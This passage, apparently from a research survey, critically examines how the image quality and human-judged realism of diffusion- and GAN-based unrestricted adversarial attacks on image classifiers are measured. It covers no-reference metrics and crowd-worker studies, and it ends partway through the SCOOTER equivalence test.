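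*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) uses the substitute described earlier, an unguided image made from the same starting noise. The VENOM attack steers Stable Diffusion towards a wrong label and stops steering whenever the victim model is already fooled. Measured against the unguided images, its LPIPS is 0.058, compared with 0.560 for SD-NAE, an attack that alters the text prompt's internal representation. SD-NAE therefore usually produces a very different picture from the unguided one.

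The unguided references sometimes depict their class poorly, so an adversarial image can closely match its reference and still show the wrong thing. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues discarded class names, such as "drake", for which Stable Diffusion seemed to generate the wrong subject, leaving 466 of ImageNet's 1,000. Even then, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 72% of the unguided images.

Some published scores seem to come from comparing images with the wrong picture. Dai and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.21 and an LPIPS of 0.72 for AutoAttack, although the attack could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. Random noise of that size lowers SSIM only to about 0.48 on flat grey, where it has the largest effect, and ordinary pictures should score much higher. The reported values are close to those of NatADiff, so the most likely explanation is that each AutoAttack image was compared with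 a different picture instead of its own original. Dai and colleagues don't state which references they used. If this explanation is right, their LPIPS and SSIM values are not evidence that AutoAttack's images are worse than AdvDiff's.

The *VENOM* paper's test on edited photographs shows the same pattern. AdvDiff's images have an SSIM of 0.23 and an LPIPS of 0.71, yet Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues describe the images from every attack as almost identical to the originals.

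### Scores from the statistics of photographs

The Natural Image Quality Evaluator (NIQE) needs no original and no human ratings. It measures how far an image's fine texture departs from that of good photographs, in four steps:

1. Convert the image to grey. From each pixel, subtract the average brightness of its neighbourhood, then divide by the neighbourhood's standard deviation plus one. A pixel of 130 in a neighbourhood with mean 120 and standard deviation 9 becomes (130 − 120)/(9 + 1) = 1.
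2. Cut the image into patches, normally 96 pixels square. In undistorted photographs, a histogram of the adjusted values is close to a bell curve, whatever the subject. Blur and noise change its shape. Fit a curve to the histogram and to the products of neighbouring values in four directions, which gives 18 numbers. Repeat at half size for a total of 36.
3. Compute the mean ν₁ and covariance Σ₁ of these 36 numbers over the image's patches.
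4. Compare them with the mean ν₂ and covariance Σ₂ from sharp patches of a fixed collection of good photographs:

NIQE = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)]

Lower scores are better. The score uses statistics similar to those in FID, but they describe patches within one image. The calculation does not depend on what the image shows, so a crisp image of a dog with six legs could score very well.

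BRISQUE (Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator) computes 36 similar numbers over the whole image, then feeds them to a regression model. Its developers trained that model on human ratings of photographs they had deliberately damaged in a few standard ways, such as blur, compression and noise. A lower score is again better.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues report both scores for edited photographs and for NatADiff's synthesised images. Their comparison includes APA, an attack that Jiang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025). APA first fine-tunes a small add-on to Stable Diffusion until the model reliably reproduces the photograph, then alters the latent to fool a stand-in classifier. APA-SG and APA-GC are two versions that compute the gradient differently. The three "Latent" rows show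 Chen, Cheng and colleagues' unguided attacks at the smaller query budget.

| Images | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | NIQE ↓ | BRISQUE ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | – | – | 5.64 | 17.58 |
| DiffAttack | 0.664 | 0.143 | 5.83 | 18.00 |
| ACA | 0.565 | 0.386 | 7.52 | 26.47 |
| APA-SG | 0.650 | 0.250 | 6.16 | 26.90 |
| APA-GC | 0.667 | 0.220 | 5.50 | 24.40 |
| NatADiff | 0.179 | 0.738 | 6.74 | 18.06 |
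| Latent-Bandits | 0.651 | 0.142 | 4.90 | 17.61 |
| Latent-SignHunter | 0.678 | 0.151 | 5.58 | 14.92 |
| Latent-SimBA | 0.721 | 0.077 | 5.69 | 17.09 |

Across all 42 settings of the attacks by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, NIQE scores range from 4.90 to 5.74 and BRISQUE scores from 14.90 to 19.00. The transfer attacks, made on stand-in classifiers, reach 7.52 on NIQE and 26.90 on BRISQUE. The team concludes that its own attacks preserve the statistics of natural images.

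The gap from the worst transfer attacks is large enough to matter, and it fits what Chen, Cheng and colleagues saw in their example images. ACA redrew whole scenes and added an extra aircraft to one, while APA distorted a brick wall and left scribbles on a racetrack. But the researchers were comparing rivals with their own method and showed only selected examples.

In 39 of the 42 settings, the attacked images have a better NIQE than the clean photographs. This suggests that NIQE does not measure naturalness directly, because otherwise nearly every version of the attack would have made photographs more natural. One plausible reason for the better scores is that ImageNet photographs are compressed JPEG files, many of them old, and passing them through a diffusion model may smooth away compression artifacts.

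If the aim is to preserve a photograph's statistics, a score well below the clean value also counts against an attack. DiffAttack's NIQE and BRISQUE scores are both closer to the clean values than those of Latent-NES, another of the new attacks, which scores 5.19 on NIQE and 16.98 on BRISQUE.

NIQE can improve even when an attack makes other scores worse. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues strengthened Latent-SimBA by guiding it towards a competing class, LPIPS worsened from 0.077 to 0.105 and then 0.137, while NIQE improved from 5.69 to 5.61 and then 5.53.

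NIQE and BRISQUE also disagree with each other, even though they use similar image statistics. Latent-Bandits has the best NIQE of the six new attacks and the worst BRISQUE. APA-GC scores better than clean photographs on NIQE but far worse on BRISQUE. Small images may also make NIQE less reliable. Chen, Cheng and colleagues computed every score at 224 × 224 pixels, which fits only four whole patches of NIQE's standard size, and four patches give a very rough estimate of the covariance of NIQE's 36 features. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the random error, but not any bias that the small size introduces.

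### Scores learned from human ratings

Other no-reference scores come from neural networks that learned to predict what people think of a picture. They differ mainly in design and in whose ratings they learned from:

- **NIMA** (Neural Image Assessment) predicts how a group of people would spread their votes from 1 to 10, and the score is the average vote. The version in these papers learned from AVA, a large collection of photographs that users of a photography contest website had rated for beauty.
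- **MUSIQ** (Multi-scale Image Quality Transformer) examines the picture at several sizes. One version learned from AVA. Another learned from KonIQ-10k, about 10,000 everyday photographs that crowd workers rated for technical quality.
- **HyperIQA** first works out what kind of content the picture has, then adjusts its scoring rule to suit.
- **TReS** combines two types of network. Its training also rewards putting images in the right order and giving a picture and its mirror image the same score.

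Higher is better for all four. HyperIQA and TReS, like MUSIQ's KonIQ version, predict technical quality more than beauty.

Adversarial noise can also distort the scores these networks give. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) tests attacks that optimise a single noise pattern to raise a score and then add it to every image. The paper measures the effect as the distance between the distributions of scores before and after the attack. For the strongest version of one such attack, the distance was 0.95 for TReS, 0.24 for HyperIQA and 0.09 for NIMA.

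An attack on an image classifier might shift the image's quality score by accident. HyperIQA and TReS both build on ResNet-50, which is also a very common target of these attacks.

### Attacked images that outscore the originals

Some attacked images score higher than the photographs they came from. Pan and colleagues applied the human-trained scores to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and their attacked versions. The table below includes ColorFool, the two diffusion attacks, and AdvST, which transfers an artistic style.

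| Images | NIMA | MUSIQ (AVA) | MUSIQ (KonIQ) | HyperIQA | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 5.15 | 4.07 | 52.66 | 0.667 | 82.01 |
| ColorFool | 5.24 | 4.05 | 52.27 | 0.662 | 78.54 |
| AdvST | 5.12 | 3.99 | 56.33 | 0.679 | 79.21 |
| ACA | 5.54 | 4.37 | 56.08 | 0.691 | 85.11 |
| SCA | 5.32 | 4.47 | 58.62 | 0.691 | 82.05 |

ACA and SCA score higher than clean photographs on all five measures, though SCA's lead on TReS is negligible. ACA has the highest NIMA and TReS of the ten attacks that Pan and colleagues compared, but it also has the worst SSIM and LPIPS, at 0.51 and 0.60. Both results can be right, because ACA may replace a photograph with a more attractive picture of something slightly different. In one of their examples, it changed both the shape of a coffee cup and its surroundings.

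Pan and colleagues repeat the ACA paper's explanation that collections such as AVA contain many retouched photographs, so networks trained on them learn to give higher scores to images that look edited, including those altered by these attacks. This probably explains part of the attacks' high scores. ColorFool images also score higher than clean photographs on NIMA, even though ColorFool uses no diffusion model and Pan and colleagues call its colours unnatural and easy to spot. The contest voters who rated AVA's photographs may simply like strong colour.

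Retouching explains the KonIQ results less well, because that collection consists of everyday photographs rated for technical quality. SCA's images score about 11% higher than clean photographs on the KonIQ version of MUSIQ and 10% higher on the AVA version. A fuller explanation is that the diffusion model makes poor photographs sharper and cleaner as it redraws them.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues report a control that supports this. They passed photographs through their fine-tuned generator without attacking any classifier. The classifiers' error rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.6%, but the average NIMA score rose from 4.99 to 5.13. The average score on CNN-IQA, another learned quality measure, rose from 0.58 to 0.63. The complete APA-GC attack reached 5.39 and 0.67, so about a third of its gain on NIMA and more than half of its gain on CNN-IQA appeared without any attack.

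The attack step seems to add the rest, perhaps because the generator has to redraw more of the image when the latent changes more. Another version of APA, which alters the text prompt's representation instead of the latent, stays closer to the original, with an LPIPS of 0.09 compared with 0.23 for APA-GC. Its NIMA score is also lower, at 5.22.

Average scores for clean photographs from the same collection also vary between papers, with a NIMA average of 5.15 in the tests by Pan and colleagues and 4.99 in those by Jiang, Chen and colleagues. That difference of 0.16 is nearly as large as SCA's lead over clean photographs. ACA's lead is 0.39 in both papers, so the gain over a paper's own clean images is probably more reliable than the raw score.

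A score above the clean value is reasonable evidence that the attack did not leave heavy blur or noise, and that the picture resembles ones that raters liked. It is not evidence that the picture still shows the right class, that it matches its original, or that people would miss the alteration. If an attack made a dull snapshot look much better, the improvement itself could cause the picture to fail SCOOTER's test of imperceptibility.

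Scores based on photograph statistics give the opposite result for ACA. In the tests by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, ACA has the worst NIQE of the transfer attacks and a BRISQUE nearly nine points worse than clean photographs. Its images could therefore be rated better or worse than real photographs, depending on which scores a paper reports.

### Different scores pick different winners

Dai and colleagues report single-image scores that favour AdvDiff strongly. The attack labelled BigGAN is the GAN attack discussed earlier.

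| Attack | LPIPS ↓ | SSIM ↑ | BRISQUE ↓ | TReS ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.72 | 0.21 | 34.4 | 69.8 |
| BigGAN | 0.50 | 0.32 | 19.4 | 80.3 |
| AdvDiffuser | 0.21 | 0.84 | 18.9 | 75.6 |
| DiffAttack | 0.15 | 0.75 | 22.6 | 67.8 |
| AdvDiff | 0.03 | 0.96 | 18.1 | 82.1 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.85 | 16.2 | 76.8 |

AdvDiff scores best on every measure except BRISQUE, where its untargeted version scores best. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the untargeted version lowers image quality, because it pushes the image away from the correct label instead of towards a particular wrong one. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tested the untargeted version and found the images so degraded that they did not count them as valid adversarial examples.

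The researchers who made this judgment developed a competing attack. They tested their own reimplementation of AdvDiff on Stable Diffusion, so the fault may lie partly in their version or its settings. Still, they and the AdvDiff team agree that image quality falls, yet AdvDiff has the best BRISQUE score in the table. BRISQUE was trained on images with blur, noise and compression, so it may miss misshapen objects altogether.

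TReS also produces odd rankings. AutoAttack's visibly noisy images score higher than DiffAttack's edited ones, and the BigGAN attack ranks second despite its flipped labels. Dai and colleagues take the gap between the BigGAN attack's poor full-reference scores and good no-reference scores as further evidence of flipping. Replacing a mushroom with a good picture of a banana would produce that gap, but so would any other large change of scene.

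In the *VENOM* test on edited photographs, AdvDiff has the best FID and Inception Score, DiffAttack the best SSIM, and VENOM the best LPIPS and TReS. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the winner depends on the measure. Some margins are small, such as LPIPS scores of 0.1399 for VENOM and 0.1404 for DiffAttack. Two papers also rank AdvDiff and DiffAttack in opposite orders on TReS. Dai and colleagues report 82.1 for AdvDiff and 67.8 for DiffAttack, while Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report 60.6 for AdvDiff and 63.8 for DiffAttack.

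Averages can also hide images that failed completely. In the test on synthesised images, AdvDiffuser has a respectable SSIM of 0.79 and LPIPS of 0.16, and the highest Inception Score, but nearly half its images are invalid, according to Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues. AdvDiff has the second-best LPIPS, 0.076, but it badly distorts some samples. They conclude that people would have to remove the corrupted images first for the comparison to be fair. A paper could reveal such failures by also reporting the worst tenth of its scores.

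### Attacks that optimise their own scores

An attack may optimise the same score that is later used to judge it, as with RiskyDiff and CLIP, and so raise its score without improving the picture. None of AdvDiff, VENOM, SCA, APA or the attacks by Chen, Cheng and colleagues includes a no-reference score in its objective.

Pan and colleagues describe ACA's objective as raising the classifier's error while lowering the mean squared pixel difference from the original image. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a full-reference score, is that difference on a logarithmic scale, so ACA partly optimises it. This seems to have helped very little. Of the ten attacks that Pan and colleagues compared, ACA has the second-worst PSNR, 11.0 decibels, while SCA, whose objective lacks the pixel-difference term, has the best, 20.6.

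APA's fine-tuning stage rewards the generator for predicting the noise added to the original photograph. Like SSIM and LPIPS, this reward favors images that stay close to the original. APA's results on those two scores therefore show how well this stage worked, but they are weaker evidence about qualities the attack didn't aim for.

Tuning can have a similar effect. VENOM smooths its steering by averaging over earlier steps. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest FID, then used FID to compare VENOM with other attacks. This probably gave VENOM little advantage, since adding the smoothing to the otherwise complete attack lowered FID only from 15.1 to 14.5, and the next-best attack had 21.3.

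The generator itself may matter more. SCA and APA both use Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose developers finished its training on images that an automatic predictor had rated at least 5 out of 10 for beauty. That predictor was trained partly on AVA, the collection of contest photographs also used to train NIMA and one version of MUSIQ. Attacks built on this generator therefore have an advantage on those scores, even though none optimises them directly.

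## Human judgements collected by the authors of attacks

To find out whether people still recognise what an image shows, or would take it for a photograph, several teams that built attacks have asked them directly. Most of the people they asked were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for short online tasks. The question can take several forms:

- "Which class is this?" tests label preservation.
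- "Is this image real or generated?" tests naturalness.
- "Which of these two is the real one?" also tests naturalness if the images show different things. If one is an altered copy of the other, the question comes closer to testing imperceptibility.
- "How natural is this, from 1 to 10?" tests naturalness too, and allows for degrees.

None of these questions tests how closely an image resembles its original. The attack teams discussed here used the first three or variants of them, and none used a rating scale.

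### Which class does the image show?

Song and colleagues tested only images that already fooled the classifier, so their success rate depended on human labels. Five workers labelled each image, and an attempt counted as a success only if the majority chose the class that the generator was meant to produce. Workers could also click "N/A" if an image fitted none of the classes. As a check, the team ran the procedure on ordinary handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

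They first attacked two digit classifiers with certified defences, which prove for most images that no sufficiently small pixel change can fool the classifier. For each classifier, the team made 1,000 adversarial images of each digit. Workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. They recognised the 1s far less often, in only 48.3% and 57.3% of cases. Without the 1s, the averages rise to 90.8% and 92.3%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a small addition may turn it into another digit or make it unreadable.

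The team also ran targeted attacks, which aim to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer. Workers chose the class the image was meant to show for 85.2% of the MNIST images, 84.2% of the house numbers, and 91.1% of the celebrity faces, which were sorted into male and female. A high rate was easier to reach for faces because a worker who guessed between the two classes instead of clicking "N/A" had an even chance of being right.

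Song and colleagues chose these datasets partly because crowd workers find the images easy to label. They considered even CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, more ambiguous. The same test would be much harder on ImageNet, because few people can choose reliably among its 1,000 classes, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test on larger and more detailed images. The attack uses StyleGAN, a GAN with two kinds of internal controls. In pictures of bedrooms, for example, its style variables control the viewpoint, furniture and colours, while its noise variables affect only fine random detail. The attack adjusts either kind of variable until the classifier fails.

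Poursaeed and colleagues tested 2,400 style-based and 2,400 noise-based adversarial images, covering ten types of scene plus cars and cats. Three workers labelled each image and could answer "Other". The majority vote matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style-based images (about 31 failures) and 99.7% of the noise-based ones (about 7), or 99.2% overall. The researchers attribute the extra failures to the coarser changes that style variables make, which left a few images unrecognisable.

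Individual workers probably agreed with the intended class less often than the majority of three, which agreed 99.2% of the time. If each worker errs independently with probability q, the majority is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, so a majority error of 0.8% implies that q is about 5%. Workers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult images, which would put the individual error rate between 0.8% and 5%. Label preservation was very good for these 12 classes at either rate.

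Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female, but they report no human labels for the altered faces. The original labels were more at risk here than in the test. They observe that the attack made some women's faces more masculine and removed some men's beards, so people might at least partly agree with the classifier's new answer.

The AdvDiff paper argues that GAN attacks often flip an image's true label, and it tests this claim on handwritten digits. Twenty participants looked for flipped labels in 50 images from a GAN attack and 50 from AdvDiff, with five images per digit in each set. They flagged a flipped label in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN attack and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff.

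The gap of 32 points is too large to be chance. Even if all 20 participants agreed about every image, so that the effective sample was only 50 images per attack, the standard errors would be about 7 points for the GAN attack and 4 for AdvDiff. The gap would still be about four times the standard error of the difference.

However, the GAN attack's rate of 42.5% is about three times the failure rate that Song and colleagues found for their own digits. AdvDiff's developers ran the GAN attack themselves, told participants to look for flips, and counted individual judgements, whereas the 2018 test used a majority vote. Any of these differences could have raised the rate.

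AdvDiff's flipped-label rate of 10.2% is also large enough to matter. AdvDiff fooled LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, in 94.2% of attempts, and the GAN attack did so in 88.5%. If the 50 images were typical of the successful ones, excluding images with flipped labels would lower these success rates to about 85% for AdvDiff and 51% for the GAN attack.

### Real or generated?

Poursaeed and colleagues also had workers classify images as real or fake. They used four groups of 2,400 images each:

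| Images | Share that workers called real |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | Not reported |
| StyleGAN images, no attack | 74.7% |
| Noise-based adversarial images | 74.3% |
| Style-based adversarial images | 70.8% |

The setup was similar to that of the label test, which suggests that each image received one majority verdict. The standard error of a share p among n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.9 points for each group. For the difference between two groups, it is about 1.3 points. The drop of 3.9 points for style-based images is about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The drop of 0.4 points for noise-based images is a third of a standard error, so it could easily be chance.

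Comparing the attacked images with ordinary StyleGAN images isolates the attack's effect. Workers called 25.3% of the ordinary images fake, and 29.2% of the images with changed style variables. This modest increase is consistent with the label test, in which style-based images also did slightly worse.

The comparison doesn't show how close the images come to photographs, because the rate at which workers called photographs real is missing. Workers who know that some images are fake will also reject some real ones. StyleGAN's unmodified images almost passed as photographs if workers called 76% of the photographs real, but fell about 20 points short if they called 95% real. According to the abstract, the adversarial images "look indistinguishable from natural images as verified by human evaluation", but the published figures can't support this. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) give the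 same results in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* and again omit the rate for photographs.

HYPE (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation), a 2019 protocol for comparing image generators, doesn't have this problem. In its untimed version, people judge an equal mix of real and generated images. The score is the percentage of answers that are wrong, including photographs called fake, so a score of 50% means people do no better than guessing. The timed version shows each image briefly, shortening the exposure after correct answers and lengthening it after mistakes. This estimates how long a person needs to see an image to tell real from fake, and a longer time means more realistic images.

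A HYPE-style score for the style-based images would depend heavily on the missing figure for how often workers called photographs real. If they called 95% of photographs real, they were wrong about 5% of the photographs and 70.8% of the adversarial images, and the score would be the average, 37.9%. If they called only 75% real, the score would be 47.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The workers also saw a mild form of the attack, which stops as soon as the classifier fails. On these scenes, that took an average of about four or five updates for noise variables and seven to nine for style variables. Further updates would make the attack stronger, as Poursaeed and colleagues point out, and would presumably also change the pictures more. When the team later selected adversarial images for training a classifier, it kept only those that had fooled the classifier within ten updates,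 to avoid unrealistic ones. The human results may therefore not hold for a version strengthened to fool other classifiers or get past a defence.

Poursaeed and colleagues argue that the 2018 GAN attack degrades image quality and that their own images stay closer to real ones. To compare the images, they plotted the features that a classification network extracts from each set of faces, but they didn't show both attacks' images to people.

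### Finding the fake in a pair

In a paired test, people who can't tell the difference will be right half the time, which provides a baseline. Song and colleagues paired each adversarial digit with a randomly chosen real one and asked workers which was synthetic.

For comparison, they ran the same test on the pixel attack PGD. It could not fool the certified classifiers with small changes, so the team raised the limit on how much it could change each pixel until it succeeded about as often as the GAN attack. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the limit became 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other. These changes are very large, and the resulting digits look obviously altered. Matching the success rates is a fair way to compare two attacks on these classifiers, but it makes it easy for the GAN attack to look more realistic than PGD.

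*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) tested two attacks on ImageNet photographs. cAdv recolours a photograph with a network that learned to colour black-and-white pictures, and tAdv adds texture from another image. Neither attack uses a GAN or a diffusion model. Workers saw an attacked photograph beside its own original for three seconds and chose the realistic one. The study used 200 adversarial images per attack and 598 workers in total, with at least ten workers judging each pair.

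For both studies, the table converts the share of correct answers, c, into a rough estimate of the share of pairs in which people recognised the fake, r. If people guess in the other pairs, they will be right in half of them, so c = r + (1 − r)/2 and r = 2c − 1.

| Attack | Real image in the pair | Pairs in which people found the fake | Implied recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 GAN attack, first classifier | Unrelated digit | 76.8% | 54% |
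| PGD, first classifier | Unrelated digit | 92.9% | 86% |
| 2018 GAN attack, second classifier | Unrelated digit | 78.2% | 56% |
| PGD, second classifier | Unrelated digit | 87.6% | 75% |
| cAdv, best version | Its own original | 52.4% | 5% |
| cAdv, worst version | Its own original | 57.3% | 15% |
| tAdv, best version | Its own original | 56.7% | 13% |
| tAdv, worst version | Its own original | 59.4% | 19% |
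| Attack that shifts pixels | Its own original | 53.0% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner pixel attack | Its own original | 50.3% | 1% |
| Iterative pixel attack | Its own original | 49.4% | None |

The 2018 GAN attack's fakes were harder to spot than PGD's, but people still found them in more than three-quarters of the pairs. People could usually tell which digit was intended and that the image was fake, so even a very simple image can keep its label without looking natural. Song and colleagues expected the attack's advantage over PGD to grow as generative models improved.

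cAdv and tAdv start from real photographs and leave most of the content in place, while the GAN makes everything from scratch, so their much lower rates don't mean they are more realistic than the GAN attack by the same margin. Three seconds is also little time to inspect two photographs.

Bhattad and colleagues fairly conclude that workers had a hard time telling the attacked images from the real ones, but this doesn't mean that the workers couldn't tell them apart at all. The paper describes 600 pairs per attack with ten judgements each, which makes at least 6,000 votes and a standard error of about 0.65 points. The best version of cAdv differs from guessing by 2.4 points, and the best version of tAdv by 6.7. The true uncertainty is larger because votes on the same picture aren't independent, but the result for tAdv is probably still not due to chance.

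The paper's text gives average scores of 0.476 for cAdv and 0.433 for tAdv, where the score is the share of showings in which workers chose the attacked image as the realistic one. But in the paper's results table, these are the scores of the best version of each attack. The averages over the four versions listed are 0.453 and 0.419.

The versions of cAdv differ in how much of the original colouring they keep. People found one version most realistic, but a different version survived defences best. The most realistic version scored 0.476 with people and still fooled the classifier 38.2% of the time after JPEG compression, which tends to remove adversarial noise. The version with the largest colour changes scored only 0.427 with people, but fooled the classifier 52.3% of the time after compression. Quoting the best realism score and the best fooling rate together would therefore combine results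 from two different versions.

Bhattad and colleagues also say that their images appear more natural than those of other attacks despite the large changes, but their figures don't support this as a general ranking. Both ordinary pixel attacks in the test did better with people than every version of cAdv and tAdv. Two versions of cAdv narrowly beat the attack that shifts pixels, and all the other versions did worse than it. The study does support the claim that an attack can make large changes to colour with only a small loss of realism.

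A result near 50% in this kind of test can also occur when the change is easy to see. If an attack repaints a grey car a believable blue, viewers will notice that the two photographs differ but may have no idea which car is the original, so they would choose the fake about half the time. To test whether people notice any difference, a researcher would have to ask whether the two images are the same.

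### Choosing among three versions

Xue and colleagues tested Diff-PGD with an online form. They drew ten photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set and attacked each one with PGD and with Diff-PGD. For each photograph, the 87 participants saw the clean original and both attacked versions in random order, and ticked all those they thought were realistic. Most participants were unfamiliar with adversarial attacks. They ticked the Diff-PGD versions more often than the PGD ones, and the team concludes that Diff-PGD is stealthier.

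That conclusion is plausible, since PGD leaves high-frequency noise all over the picture, while Diff-PGD's changes are smoother and follow the objects in it. But the test was well suited to exposing PGD. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 out of 255, twice the limit that AdvDiff's developers used for pixel attacks. Participants also read on the form that someone had attacked some of the images "by adding malicious noise", so they knew to look for the flaw that PGD produces. A participant checking for noise might tick a smooth image without considering whether its shapes or textures looked right.

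The wording also mixes two questions: whether an image looks natural and whether it has been altered. Participants had to choose "realistic" images, but the warning about attacks gave them a reason to look for signs of alteration. They could do this by comparing the three versions of the same scene, which were shown side by side. Someone who would have accepted the PGD image on its own might have rejected it next to a cleaner copy.

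Participants could tick any number of the three versions, so no fixed rate corresponds to guessing. The relevant test of realism is therefore how often they ticked Diff-PGD images compared with clean photographs. Xue and colleagues show the rates for all three versions in a bar chart, without giving the numbers, and their written conclusion compares only Diff-PGD with PGD. They also don't specify whether participants saw the Diff-PGD output that obeys the pixel limit or the denoised one.

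The small number of photographs is a bigger weakness than the number of people. The survey collected up to 870 answers about only ten photographs. Noise is easiest to see on plain surfaces, so PGD could look far worse in a sample with four plain backgrounds than in one with none. Asking more people about the same photographs would not fix this. Bhattad and colleagues used 200 images per attack, which is much better, although the images came from only ten ImageNet classes.

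### Careless answers and claims of no difference

Some crowd workers click at random to finish quickly. In a label test, this makes the attack look less successful, because random answers rarely match the intended class when there are many to choose from. In a realism test, it makes the fakes seem harder to detect. Suppose that attentive workers find the fake in 60% of pairs, and that a fifth of all votes are random. The measured detection rate will be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Random clicks also shrink the measured gap between real and generated images when workers judge them one at a time.

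Attention checks, such as a few images with an obvious answer, would help identify these workers. As precautions, Bhattad and colleagues limited each worker to five rounds and ignored anyone who finished the study in under 30 seconds. Song and colleagues' trial with ordinary digits showed that majority votes were reliable for labels, but it didn't test how carefully workers looked for fakes. Poursaeed and colleagues and Xue and colleagues describe no such checks.

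Small studies also favour an attack if its developers treat "no significant difference" as evidence that two sets of images look the same. With 50 images per group and about 75% of them judged real, the standard error of the difference is nearly 9 percentage points. A true gap of 15 points would often fail to reach significance, and the developers could then report that people saw no difference.

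In the large StyleGAN study, the measured drop in realism from ordinary StyleGAN images to noise-based adversarial ones was 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 2.9 points to a rise of about 2.1. This rules out a large loss of realism, but even a study this large can't show that the two kinds of image look exactly as real. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 14,600 images per group. To claim that two sets look equally real, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. None of these studies used this method, which is called equivalence testing.

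## The SCOOTER study: six attacks rated under one protocol

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER around the equivalence test that earlier human studies lacked. They described a prototype in a 2024 extended abstract, *How Real Is Real?*, which complained that few papers on unrestricted attacks used human raters and that none offered "statistically significant insights". The second claim is too harsh if taken literally, because some differences in the earlier studies were too large to be chance. But each team used its own questions, images and victim model, so nobody could fairly compare one attack's results with another's. In the full study, 346 people rated images from six attacks under almost the same procedure.

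### Screening and rating

Fazlija and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and ran a separate experiment for each attack. SemAdv had 74 raters, cAdv and NCF had 61 each, and three diffusion attacks had 50 each.

Participants first had to pass two tests. In the colour-vision test, they had to name the digit in each of five pictures made of coloured dots, or say that there was none, without a mistake. In the comprehension check, they saw six pairs of photographs, each with one real and one edited, and had to find the edited one in at least five pairs. The researchers had made these edits by hand with an online photo editor so that participants wouldn't learn what a particular attack looked like.

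Those who passed rated 106 images, one at a time, on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". Fifty were real photographs and 50 were attacked images. The other six were attention checks: three badly corrupted photographs, and three pictures with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. Each participant got a separate random selection drawn from about 3,000 photographs, so on average a participant saw both the real and attacked versions of less than one photograph.

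Of the 128 people recruited for the SemAdv experiment, 17 were screened out by the colour-vision test, 16 by the comprehension check and 5 by the attention checks. Screening removes careless raters, who would have made the attacks look better, but the comprehension check also removes people who are bad at spotting edits, which could make the attacks look worse. To test this, SCOOTER added back seven people from the cAdv experiment who had got only four pairs right. The gap between the average ratings of real and attacked images fell from 2.59 to 2.54, so the strictness of the check made little difference.

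### The photographs, the victim and the attacks

The real photographs came from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Fazlija and colleagues removed those that showed no ImageNet object or more than one, then chose the ones the victim model classified correctly with the most confidence. They inspected these by hand and replaced or cropped any with watermarks, borders, filters or other visible editing. This left 2,966 photographs, about three per class.

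The victim was a ResNet-50 that another team had adversarially trained, which means that they had trained it on attacked images until small pixel changes rarely fooled it. All six attacks had full access to this model and could aim for any wrong label:

- **SemAdv** (2018) shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture and leaves the brightness alone, trying up to 1,000 shifts.
- **cAdv** is the recolouring attack by Bhattad and colleagues.
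- **NCF** (Natural Color Fool) divides the picture into segments and recolours each one using a library of realistic colours.
- **DiffAttack** edits the photograph's latent while preserving its layout.
- **AdvPP** samples new images from a diffusion model that favours pictures close in meaning to the original, while steering them towards a wrong label.
- **ACA** also edits the latent but moves much further from the original picture.

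An early version of the paper credited a different attack also called DiffAttack. The settings the researchers list, such as the weights on the attention maps, belong to the 2023 attack by Chen and colleagues.

### How the equivalence test works

Let Δ be the true average rating of real photographs minus that of attacked images. Fazlija and colleagues treat the two sets as equivalent if Δ lies between −0.2 and +0.2. To show this, they have to reject two hypotheses: that Δ is below −0.2, and that Δ is above +0.2. Each gets a one-sided test:

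t_L = (Δ̂ + 0.2) / SE

t_U = (Δ̂ − 0.2) / SE

Here Δ̂ is the observed gap and SE is its standard error. An attack passes if t_L is above about 1.7 and t_U is below about −1.7. The standard error comes from a statistical model that allows for harsh raters and odd-looking pictures, because 50 ratings from one person are not independent.

In the AdvPP experiment, real photographs averaged 0.587 and attacked images averaged −0.519, so the gap was 0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106. This easily passes the first test because it is far above −0.2. The second test requires a gap well below +0.2, but the observed gap exceeds +0.2 by 0.906.

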